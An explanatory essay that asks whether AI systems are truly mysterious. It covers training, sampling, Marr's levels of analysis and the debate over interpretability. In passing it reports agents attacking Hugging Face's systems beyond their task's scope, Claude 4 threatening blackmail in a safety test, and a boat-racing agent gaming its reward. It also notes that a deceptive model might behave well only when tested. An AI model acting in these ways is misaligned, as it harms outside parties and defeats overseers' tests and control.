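# Unpredictable or Mysterious? What It Means to Say That Nobody Understands AI Systems

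## What people write and what training produces

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the network does. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, without a person choosing them, and the finished network often does things that its makers did not foresee. Many people infer from this that such systems are a mystery, or that nobody understands them, which combines two separate claims. The first is that nobody can say in advance exactly what a system will output, and the second is that nobody can say how it produces its output. Either can be true while the other is false, and working out which holds for a language model (a network that reads and writes text) requires knowing how people make one.

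### From one unit to trillions of weights

A single unit does very little arithmetic. Suppose it receives two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, over connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and has a threshold of 0.5. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The sum exceeds the threshold by 0.1, so the unit passes on 0.1. If the second weight were −0.8, the sum would be 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the unit would pass on nothing. Working models use various formulas for the last step, but their units all multiply, add and then transform the sum.

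A network stacks units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Adding layers increases the amount of arithmetic but doesn't change the kind. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026). Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years.

### The recipe

Before training starts, people write an architecture (the plan of units and connections), an objective (a formula that scores the network's output) and a training procedure. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published all three in *Olmo 3* (2025) for a pair of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Their architecture is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and a transformer's calculation at each token can use the tokens before it. In three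 of every four layers, the team limited this range to a window of 4,096 tokens. Other laboratories document even smaller choices. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers replaced one mathematical function with another in the step that routes each token to only some groups of units.

The main objective is next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the formula penalises it according to the probability *p* that it gave to the token that did come next:

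loss = −ln *p*

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The goal of training is to minimize the average loss over all the training text. For Olmo 3, that text came to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other material.

The training procedure specifies, among other things, the order of the text and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. People design this procedure partly by trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues used a higher peak learning rate for their larger model than for their smaller one, and noted that this was unintuitive. For the later stages of training, where they found theory less developed, they ran four learning rates side by side for 36 hours and compared the results.

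### What gradient descent does with it

The adjusting itself falls to gradient descent, a method that changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. The single unit above is enough to show a step. Suppose that it should have passed on 0.3 and not 0.1, and take the square of the gap, 0.04, as the error. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight: −0.4 for the first weight and −0.2 for the second. Raising either weight therefore reduces the error, and raising the first helps twice as fast, because its input is twice as large. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight moves from 0.8 to 0.84 and the second from −0.4 to −0.38. The unit now passes on 0.15, which is still wrong but closer. (In practice training adjusts the threshold as well.)

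In a language model, the same calculus runs backwards from the loss through all the layers and yields a small correction for each weight. The weights start out random. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the network makes trillions of predictions during training while a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to bring those predictions closer to the right answers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, each adjustment was based on about 8 million tokens, so the first and longest stage of training, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took a little under 700,000 rounds. Each round could alter all 32 billion weights, which makes more than 20 quadrillion small changes in about six weeks. Nobody decided on any of these changes individually. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared the work to gardening, telling Quanta Magazine that a person can water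 and weed and still ask "how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

The training objective almost completely determines what the network should predict for text that occurs in the training data. If a string of tokens appears a hundred times, followed sixty times by one token and forty times by another, the network minimizes its loss by assigning them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses a table of these observed frequencies as the exact solution that training approximates. But most questions that people type into a chatbot contain some string that nobody has written before, and the table has no entry for it. The network's predictions then depend on whatever general procedures training has built into its weights.

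Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. This stage has grown, and Kimi made K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by running reinforcement learning on K3 across hundreds of kinds of task. As before, people write the scoring rule or the program that does the scoring at each stage, and gradient descent finds the weights.

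### One token at a time

A finished model produces an answer one token at a time. It takes in the user's text and computes a list of probabilities for the next token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and the list gives "sunny" 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "wet" 0.2. The program that runs the model draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the program writes "sunny"; if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, "cold"; and if it is higher, "wet". The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the longer text through the model and draws from the new list, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

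This random draw is called sampling, and it is the simplest reason why the same question can get two different answers. Drawing "cold" instead of "sunny" early in an answer changes every list that follows. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.95 at each step, a 200-token answer would contain only the most likely tokens about once in 28,500 runs. Engineers can switch sampling off and have the program always choose the most likely token, although quirks of hardware and software can still make two runs differ. They usually leave some randomness in, which explains, without any theory of machine minds, why even a person who knew every probability in every list would have to wait to see which answer came out.

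Why did "sunny" get 0.5 in the list? The network computed that number with multiplications and additions that anyone with the weights could repeat. Whether this answers the question depends on what kind of explanation the person asking wants.

### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that one has to understand an information-processing machine at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The middle level is how it represents information and what algorithm, or step-by-step method, it applies. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices (top) by adding decimal digits and carrying (middle), using gears or transistors (bottom).

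A conventional, hand-written chess engine shows why the middle level matters. At the top level, the engine receives a position and returns a move that should help it win. In the middle, it might list the legal moves, follow each one and its possible replies for three moves, score the resulting positions by counting a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, and play the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best reply. At the bottom, a processor executes code written in a language such as C++. Another engine with the same purpose, running on the same processor, could work quite differently in the middle, for example by looking up the position in a database of old games.

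A human opponent would want to know which engine they are playing. The engine that looks three moves ahead will fall for a trap that takes four moves to close, while the engine with the stored games will play badly once the opponent steers into a position that nobody has played. Knowing the machine's purpose wouldn't help the opponent find either weakness, since both engines have the same purpose. A printout of the processor's electrical states would contain the answer in some sense, but few opponents could find it there. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with many options at each, so that a fact about one seldom determines the next.

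*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scale to trained networks. People know the top level because they wrote the objective. At the bottom level, anyone with the weights can read each number and record the activity of each unit, though for many leading models only the company that made them has the weights. The middle level is the algorithm. In a hand-written program it comes before the code, but a language model's algorithms "are not pre-defined", as Ku and colleagues put it. Suppose engineers train a network on chess games. They choose the layers and supply the games, but nobody enters a search depth or the value of a knight. If the network comes to use anything of the kind, somebody has to investigate to find out. Scholars disagree about how much this gap matters, and some hold that knowing the top and bottom levels is enough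 to count as understanding.

Part of that disagreement may come from applying the levels to different things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier writers applied Marr's scheme to the learning process. The middle level is then the training algorithm, and the bottom level is the choice of architecture and software. People wrote all of this, so no level is missing. If the scheme is applied to the finished network instead, the middle level is whatever procedure the weights carry out. "We know the algorithm" is true of gradient descent, but it does not follow that anybody knows how the resulting model adds 73 and 37. The model could get 110 by memorising the sum, by carrying digits as schoolchildren do, or by some method that no school teaches.

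The top level, what a system was trained to do, is still useful for predicting its behavior. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues review, reasoned from the objective alone that a next-token predictor should do better when the right answer is common text than when it is rare, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Later models may well count better, but knowing the training objective led to a correct and rather surprising prediction. The tests don't show how GPT-4 counted when it got the number right.

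### Predicting, explaining, understanding

The counting experiment also shows that "predict" has two senses. Predicting a system in detail means saying exactly what it will output on a given occasion. Predicting it in aggregate means saying how it will behave on average, or how often it will do a given thing. McCoy and colleagues made an aggregate prediction. They could not have used the same reasoning to predict which wrong number GPT-4 would give for a particular list.

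Explaining an output, or a pattern of outputs, means identifying the steps that produced it. Understanding a system is broader and means being able to say how it produces its behaviour and what would change that behaviour. Someone who has watched the chess engine fall into long traps in eight games out of ten can predict roughly how often it will do so, but can't explain why. Someone who knows that the engine searches three moves ahead can explain the losses and say that a deeper search would prevent many of them. They would understand the engine better if they also knew how it scores a position. Understanding comes in degrees, and a person can have a fair amount of it without being able to predict the engine's next move.

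When people lack this kind of understanding of a language model, the cause may be their current tools. Researchers can already read and alter any weight or any unit's activity, but, as Quanta Magazine reports, these numbers do not provide an explanation. Better methods of analysis might change that, in which case the mystery would be temporary. Wattenberg thought the field was well ahead of where it had been five years earlier.

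The limit could instead be the human mind. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges gives the example of a model writing a poem. Each word depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the exact values of millions or billions of weights, and nobody can hold all of that in mind at once. A computer can trace the causes, but its summary tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in. If that is the obstacle, a perfect instrument could record the whole mechanism without helping people understand it, though a mind with a larger memory might follow the record easily.

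The difficulty could also lie in the system itself. Gyges suggests that if a network wasted nothing, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the entire network. Even someone with unlimited memory could not shorten that explanation. This is Gyges's prediction about more advanced systems. Current ones do not look so efficient, because researchers have found models in which many separate clusters of components do exactly the same job.

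## How the claim that AI is a mystery is argued

In an October 2025 speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." The contrast leaves out machines that are hard to predict but not mysterious, such as a pinball table. Clark also said that AI companies are growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand," a more modest claim that few people in the field would dispute. The claim that AI is mysterious needs an argument, and the usual one starts from the fact that AI systems surprise the people who make them.

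### Not fully, not at all, not ever

Claims that AI is a mystery vary in strength, and the weakest and most common is that nobody fully understands it. In September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that AI's makers can't fully control it "because they don't fully understand it." *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) reports that in November the physicist Barak Shoshany showed a university audience a slide that read "no one fully understands how they actually work!" Some put this more mildly. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker from Anthropic called the models "a little bit of a mystery" even to the people training them. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist in San Diego, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that "we're not completely ignorant", though he found it very mysterious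 that the models can learn language at all.

Other statements omit the word "fully". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Business Today (2023) in an interview about language models, "We haven't the faintest idea". Three months later, he said in an opening statement to the US Senate, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), that the models' internal principles of operation "remain a mystery". The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI said "We don't understand how neural networks work" and that Neel Nanda, who leads research on how they work at Google DeepMind, strongly agreed.

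None of these researchers calls AI a complete mystery. Russell comes nearest, but in written testimony for the same hearing Russell (2023) described the principles of operation as "unknown", which suggests that "mystery" meant only "unknown". Amodei says that people lack understanding at "a specific or precise level", such as why a model chooses certain words over others. On another occasion, also reported by The Algorithmic Bridge, Amodei guessed that people might understand 3% of how neural networks work. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a forum post, grants despite its title that people understand the training procedure and the architecture, but says they don't know the algorithms that the finished model runs. A researcher interviewed by the University of Washington (2024) likewise reported "almost no understanding" of the mechanisms in the middle, above the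 number crunching.

These people are mostly describing the gap at Marr's middle level, so "we don't understand it" usually means "we don't know its algorithms". Scientific American shows how easily a reader could miss this. One of its articles describes inventors as "baffled" by what their systems can do, and a few lines later explains that at one level researchers understand language models "perfectly well". (Olivia Guest and colleagues attack the claim that nobody understands these systems, even in its qualified form.)

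The strongest claim is that people cannot understand AI, now or later. In 2023, The Conversation published a long article arguing something close to this, under a headline that AI will soon become "impossible for humans to comprehend". The author recounts that in 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited a "learning machine" that Wilfred Taylor had built in London, and found that Taylor couldn't explain how it worked. David Rumelhart, who helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s, recalled of his own early models that "we just didn't understand them." The author argues that neural networks have been opaque throughout their history. Researchers modelled them on the brain, which they didn't understand either, and wanted systems that would adapt without instruction. As engineers added layers, the path from input to output grew longer and harder to follow. The author concludes that the more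 AI affects people's lives, the less they are likely to understand it.

The argument combines a history of people who did not understand their machines with a forecast that the gap will widen. Neither establishes a limit on what can be understood. Taylor spent several years building one device by hand, and some forty years later Cowan complained that the published papers still didn't make clear how it worked, but the fault may lie as much with the papers as with the machine. The author also quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote that "without huge effort" a program's workings can remain mysterious, which leaves open what huge effort might achieve. The author concludes that researchers have pursued the unknown and "maybe even the unknowable".

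The article cites the journalist Richard Waters, who wrote in 2018 that there was no way to track a network's processing to find out why it gave a particular answer. This turned out to be too pessimistic, because by 2025 researchers at Anthropic could do it for some answers. They did so by identifying features, which are combinations of neurons that become active together and correspond to concepts. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". The researchers had found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

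Amodei therefore holds the second claim without the third. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will develop something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, is hopeful too, judging by the title of his Time article of 30 November 2026, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*.

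### The argument from surprise

People who infer mystery from surprise seldom set out their reasoning. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody designed what the network has learned.
2. The network's behaviour surprises the people who made it.
3. Whatever its makers can neither predict nor explain is a mystery.

Clark's speech contains all the parts of the argument that the network is a mystery. He compares making AI to growing something "of complexity you could not have possibly hoped to design yourself". He recalls a decade of being hit "again and again" by wild new capabilities. In a preamble to the published text, he describes something complex inside the systems "which we can neither fully explain or predict".

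The argument has a gap. The third premise applies only to things that their makers can neither predict nor explain, and the first two premises don't establish that a network is one of them. Something that nobody designed may still have an explanation, and an engineer who was surprised by a system last week may be able to predict what it will do next week.

### Undesigned things that people understand

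The first premise is largely true, since gradient descent sets the weights rather than a person. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen that developers are "sort of growing" AI systems and have far less power to design specific behaviours than they do with traditional software.

The claim that AI is a mystery is truer of its mechanisms than of its behaviour. One reader of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* pointed out that companies deliberately train chatbots to refuse certain requests. Another predicted that every language model good at chess would turn out to have had plenty of chess in its training data. In these cases people choose the behaviour, or at least supply the training data for it, but they don't choose the weights that produce it.

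Something that nobody chose may still have an explanation. Nobody designed the human heart, but physiologists can say how it pumps blood and what would stop it. Amodei's own comparisons, in a footnote, include snowflakes, economies and the development of the brain, which he says people understand "at the level of principles but not in detail". A snowflake has six sides because of how water molecules arrange themselves in ice. Its exact branches depend on the temperatures and humidities it passed through as it fell, which nobody recorded. Someone who knows why it has six sides but not how its branches formed still understands a good deal about snowflakes.

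When something has no design to consult, people have to investigate how it works, as physiologists did with the heart. In another reply to the forum post, a commenter applied this distinction to human products. Questions about why bridges, aircraft and hand-written software behave as they do tend to have straightforward answers, while the same questions about new plant varieties, most medicines and trained networks tend not to. The commenter thought it at least a little misleading to tell the public that nobody has any idea how medicines work, and had the same doubt about saying this of AI.

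The post's defender answered that people feel safe with AI partly because they assume that somebody wrote it and understands it. Learning otherwise would rightly change their minds, whatever they think about plants. This is a reasonable point about what the public should know and how much it should worry, but it gives no reason to think that a network's algorithms are harder to discover than how a drug works.

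### What surprise shows

AI systems do surprise their makers. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, published a recording of a program they had been training to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat drove through a high-scoring barrel in the middle of the course, turned hard, bounced off some walls, caught fire and drove through the barrel again, and it repeated this indefinitely. Nobody had planned this, but it happened because the training procedure rewarded a high score and the barrel kept adding to the score. Clark tells the story as a reason for fear, and perhaps it is one. But it is a poor example of a mystery, because it was clear why the boat circled, even if it may not have been clear how the network steered it.

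A more serious surprise came in July 2026, when OpenAI gave a group of AI agents a coding benchmark to solve and they attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked. VandeHei and Allen report that one agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and had concluded that they should continue. This reasoning may explain the attack, but it needs checking, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its actions. Still, the investigators were able to learn something about the cause of an attack that OpenAI had failed to foresee.

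People have long discussed how understanding a machine relates to predicting what it will do. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Some later critics of machine intelligence turned this into the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him.

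Turing said machines surprised him because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise anyone commit a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that once a mind has a fact, all the consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it." This assumption is often useful, but it's false. For example, anyone who can multiply has the knowledge needed to find 7,919 × 6,841, but hardly anyone knows the answer before working it out.

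Turing was defending machines against the charge that they could do nothing new, but his reply also applies to the argument from surprise. Both arguments assume that anyone who understands a machine will foresee what it does. Lovelace's successors took it for granted that people understand their machines and concluded that the machines can't surprise them. People who now call AI a mystery rely on the same assumption when they conclude from its surprising behavior that they can't understand it. Both inferences fail if someone can understand a machine without foreseeing everything it does.

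Turing could be surprised by circuits he understood, but that does not show that anybody understands a language model. When a circuit surprised him, he could go back through his reasoning and find the mistaken assumption about the voltage that explained the surprise. Someone who has a language model's weights can also go back through the calculation, number by number, but will only arrive at the same surprising answer, without finding where their expectation went wrong. The explanation is missing because nobody knows the algorithm, and it would be missing even if everyone had expected the answer.

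### Mysterious to whom?

The third premise is that anything its makers can neither predict nor explain is a mystery. If that is what "mystery" means, the conclusion is only that the system's makers can't currently predict or explain it. A stronger conclusion requires treating mystery as a property of the system.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, denied that anything has such a property. His main example is vitalism, the theory that a special force moves living things. The physicist Lord Kelvin, who favoured it, wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Biochemists went on to explain a great deal of it. Muscles worked in the same way before and after; the only change was in what people knew. Ignorance, as Yudkowsky puts it, "exists in the map, not in the territory". (The philosopher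 Paul Humphreys builds a similar point into his definition of opacity, which is always opacity to somebody.)

Yudkowsky lists four signs that an explanation merely restates a mystery. It stops people's curiosity without helping them anticipate anything. It has no moving parts, only a substance or force that does whatever the facts require. Its supporters are proud of their ignorance. And the thing it is meant to explain remains as baffling as before. Yudkowsky thinks "vital force" shows all four signs, since it could explain a hand that absorbed heat as well as one that gave it off.

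Clark and Amodei do better than the vitalists because neither is proud of not knowing. Clark hopes that people will come to understand the "creature", and Amodei considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. Their talk of growing AI is more doubtful when somebody offers it as an explanation. In a safety test, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Saying that people grow these systems instead of building them explains why no engineer has an explanation ready, but it doesn't explain the threat, because it would have fitted just as well if the model had ignored the emails.

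Several readers of the essay thought it unfair to the vitalists. Kelvin's words "hitherto entered on" limit his claim to the science of his time. Vitalism also made at least one prediction, that chemistry alone could not duplicate the products of living things, and Friedrich Wöhler contradicted it by synthesising urea, a component of urine. On this view, vitalism was an ordinary hypothesis that proved wrong. The objection weakens Yudkowsky's example more than his principle, because Kelvin's ignorance was still a fact about Kelvin rather than about muscles.

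The principle rules out things that are mysterious in themselves, but it allows for things that no human being could ever understand, because some gaps in human knowledge may come from the limits of human ability. Someone who calls AI incomprehensible could mean that it is beyond human understanding in this way. By Yudkowsky's argument, they would then have to explain what prevents human beings from understanding it, and a list of surprising outputs doesn't explain that.

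### From "not yet" to "never"

Popular accounts often make the stronger claim, that AI is beyond human understanding, without arguing for it. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* began by stating that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their language models work. A few paragraphs later it described a technology with "capabilities beyond human understanding", having given no argument in between that the companies could never find out. It also reported that the heads of the big AI companies expect people to learn to understand these machines better. It quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as conceding that "We certainly have not solved interpretability", but he was talking about a research problem.

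A few small wording changes can turn a gap in current knowledge into a permanent mystery. A writer cuts two adverbs to save space, and "nobody has yet fully explained how the model does this" becomes "nobody has explained how the model does this". That easily becomes "nobody can explain it", since in ordinary English "can't" often means "can't at the moment". A reader may then take "can't" to mean "never could". A statement about what some people knew on a certain date has become a claim about a permanent limit, without any new evidence.

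Writers also link the inability to predict AI systems with the inability to explain them. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, attributes the mystery of language models' inner workings partly to their "hard-to-predict behaviors". An older Nautilus article argues in the opposite direction: nobody knows quite how neural networks work, "And that means no one can predict when they might fail." McCoy and colleagues' counting experiment is a counterexample to that inference, since they predicted where GPT-4 would fail without knowing how it counted.

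Like Nautilus, Amodei argues that we can't predict AI systems because we don't understand them, but his case is stronger because he is concerned with deception. A model inclined to deceive people might behave well whenever someone tested it, so its record would be a poor guide to what it would do later. He compares relying on such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In this case, knowing how the model works could support a prediction that its past behaviour can't. The argument doesn't apply to counting errors, which a model has no reason to hide.

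The discussion sometimes includes a third kind of ignorance, about the effects of AI. VandeHei and Allen quote Altman as writing of very capable AI, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that "no one fully understands the consequences of this." An engineer in 1900 could have known every part of a car engine without foreseeing suburbs and motorway traffic, and a complete account of a language model's algorithms would leave its effects on employment just as uncertain.

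### Looking inside and understanding what is there

The phrase "black box" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it for a device whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose inside they can't. Shoshany wrote on the slide that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands them. Henry, an amateur researcher who was there to give a short talk arguing the opposite, replied that the slide combined two claims: that people can't look inside, and that they haven't finished understanding what they see there.

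The first claim is true of somebody who uses a model through a chat window and sees only the input and output text, but not of anyone who has the weights. Henry calls this a limit of access, "not of the technology". The second claim is true of everybody, and Henry accepts it. He doubts that perfect understanding is achievable, but he takes this as a reason to build better tools.

The forum post defends "black box" in a footnote, arguing that a person can learn little more about a network's algorithms from its numbers than they could learn from an encrypted computation without the key. This is partly right. The researcher interviewed by the University of Washington similarly said that a mechanic can explain what each part under a car's hood is for, whereas the individual numbers in a language model have no meaning of their own. But encryption is meant to stop people from reading something,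 and nobody arranged a network's weights to do that. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, it began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A person without the key to an encrypted computation couldn't make such a precise change and know what it would do.

The second kind of ignorance could last a long time. Henry compares AI systems to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. The example supports Henry's point that a system can be open to inspection and only partly understood. It also suggests that progress may be slow, since forty years have not been enough for 302 neurons, and Amodei hopes to make sense of far larger networks in five to ten. Researchers who study artificial networks do have one large advantage,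 which is that they can switch off part of a model and watch what changes. Henry notes that neuroscientists can't do this nearly as cleanly with a living brain.

Access can also give investigators more evidence than they can analyze themselves. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the agents' written reasoning and so much other evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

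## The reply that we understand these systems because we built them

Nearly everyone quoted so far thinks that people lack some kind of understanding of neural networks, though they disagree about how much. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks that experts already have that understanding. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say that nobody knows how these systems work. Mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, is at least about something that nobody designed. When people apply it to a machine that engineers made, Guest and her colleagues call it mysticism.

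They list three things that people know about a network. People know its structure because they designed and built it. They also know its purpose and the mathematical function it should approximate, which maps each input to a target output. For a network that checks X-rays, the structure is the plan of layers and units, the purpose is to help doctors find broken bones, and the function maps each image to "broken" or "not broken".

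The systems still surprise people who know all this. Guest and colleagues answer that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people can't predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. Its equations fit on a page. If it swings hard enough, nobody can predict where it will be a minute later, but physicists don't conclude from this that they fail to understand double pendulums.

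This is a good answer to the argument from surprise, but it only removes a reason to think that people don't understand networks. Any reason to think that they do has to come from the three items on the list.

### What a builder knows

Alon Zakai, whose fields are computer science and neuroscience, published a reply in June 2026. Zakai accepts all three items, which cover the top and bottom of Marr's three levels but leave out the algorithm in the middle. Zakai thinks researchers mean the algorithm when they say they don't understand language models.

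Zakai illustrates the gap with a phone app that counts carbohydrates and vitamins, which can matter a great deal to someone with diabetes. The user knows what the app is for, and an engineer could inspect its code. Zakai still wouldn't use it without knowing whether its figures came from a database that experts had checked and whether it allowed for nutrients that interfere with the absorption of others. Two apps could look the same on screen but differ on both points.

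Gyges draws almost the same line between what people do and don't understand. People understand the architecture, gradient descent and the objective, because somebody had to write them as code. They don't deeply understand the finished product. Gyges asked Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, a metre with six stressed beats to the line, and got one. Gyges could say why the poem was in that metre, because the request specified it, and why the model could write about bees, because its training data included writing about them. But Gyges had no idea what inside the network produced the lines.

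Gyges is skeptical of machine minds and readily calls a language model "glorified autocomplete" and a bundle of statistics. But Gyges adds that you learn almost nothing about a particular river from knowing that rivers are just water. Someone can therefore agree with skeptics about what kind of thing a language model is and still think that nobody knows how it writes a poem.

The word "built" obscures part of the disagreement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, states that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", and compares studying them to studying nature. "Grown" describes the weights, but the architecture and the training program are built. Gyges points out that engineers usually reverse-engineer a product because its maker won't tell them how it works, whereas AI companies have to reverse-engineer their own products.

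Guest's web page *Critical AI* opens with Lovelace's remark about what people know how to order a machine to do. The remark is a fair description of a hand-written program, and the people who write one usually understand it because they had to know the steps to write them down. The people who train a language model know how to order a computer to reduce a loss, but they could not have specified the resulting weights themselves. As Quanta Magazine reports, researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. Building a model therefore gives people knowledge of the choices they made, which did not include the values of the weights.

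### One unit and many

The most interesting part of the preprint is a comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It calculates a weighted sum of the inputs, *z*, and turns it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate how likely a patient is to miss an appointment, and finds that *z* = −2 + 0.7 × (appointments missed before) fits its records. A patient who has missed two gets *z* = −0.6 and a probability of 0.35. One who has missed three gets *z* = 0.1 and a probability of 0.52. Statisticians understand this method, logistic regression, thoroughly. A unit in a neural network does much the same arithmetic, and in some networks exactly the same. Guest and colleagues argue that people who understand one such unit have a mechanistic understanding of hundreds or thousands of them.

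Zakai answers that many units can do things that one cannot. For example, a hallway light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. A single unit would compute *z* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and output "on" if *z* is above zero. With both switches down the output must be "off", so *c* can't be positive. With only one switch up it must be "on", so *w*₁ + *c* and *w*₂ + *c* must both be positive, and so must their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. Because *c* isn't positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* is at least as large as that sum, so it is positive too. Any weights that give the right output in the first three cases therefore give the wrong one, "on", when both switches are up.

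Three units can do the job in more than one way. Suppose each unit passes on only the amount by which the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. In a "counting" network, one unit passes on *a* + *b*, another passes on whatever part of *a* + *b* is above 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 with one switch up and 2 − 2 = 0 with both up. In a "comparing" network, one unit passes on *a* − *b* and another passes on *b* − *a*, each only when the difference is positive, and the output is their sum. This also gives 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match.

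The two networks have the same purpose, the same kind of unit and the same outputs in all four cases. Suppose somebody leaves both switches halfway, at 0.5. The counting network adds the two values to get 1 and outputs "on", while the comparing network finds no difference between them and outputs "off". A person who knew only how each unit worked and what the network was for could not have predicted its output without also knowing its algorithm.

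The example also partly supports Guest and colleagues. Each network has only six weights and a few thresholds, and anyone who reads them can work out whether it is counting or comparing. If knowing the structure includes knowing all the weights, then the structure determines the algorithm. But a person can know all the weights without knowing the algorithm because, as Turing argued, we don't see every consequence of a fact as soon as we learn it. Working out the algorithm takes a minute with six weights, but nobody knows how to do it for a whole language model with billions.

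Logistic regression is also easy to understand in a way that a network isn't. In the clinic's formula, the weight of 0.7 means that each missed appointment doubles the odds of missing the next. A statistician who says "I understand this model" usually means that they know the formula and can read its weights like this. In the hallway networks, raising switch *a* turns the light on if *b* is down and off if *b* is up, so *a* has no single effect. The comparison with logistic regression therefore holds for the arithmetic but not for the fitted model, which is the part that people find hard to understand.

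### Any algorithm in principle

Zakai's next step is more general. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can match practically any function from inputs to outputs as closely as anyone likes. A large enough network that runs in a loop can also carry out any algorithm that a computer can. (A transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, but it gets the effect of a loop when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.) Knowing that a system consists of such units therefore rules out almost nothing about what it does with them, just as knowing that a document consists of letters rules out almost nothing about its content.

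These proofs only show what networks could do. An empty notebook could contain any theorem, but that doesn't make it mysterious. Zakai grants the point. A particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and nobody knows whether gradient descent can find more than a small fraction of the algorithms that networks could implement. So the argument needs evidence that trained networks use procedures worth discovering.

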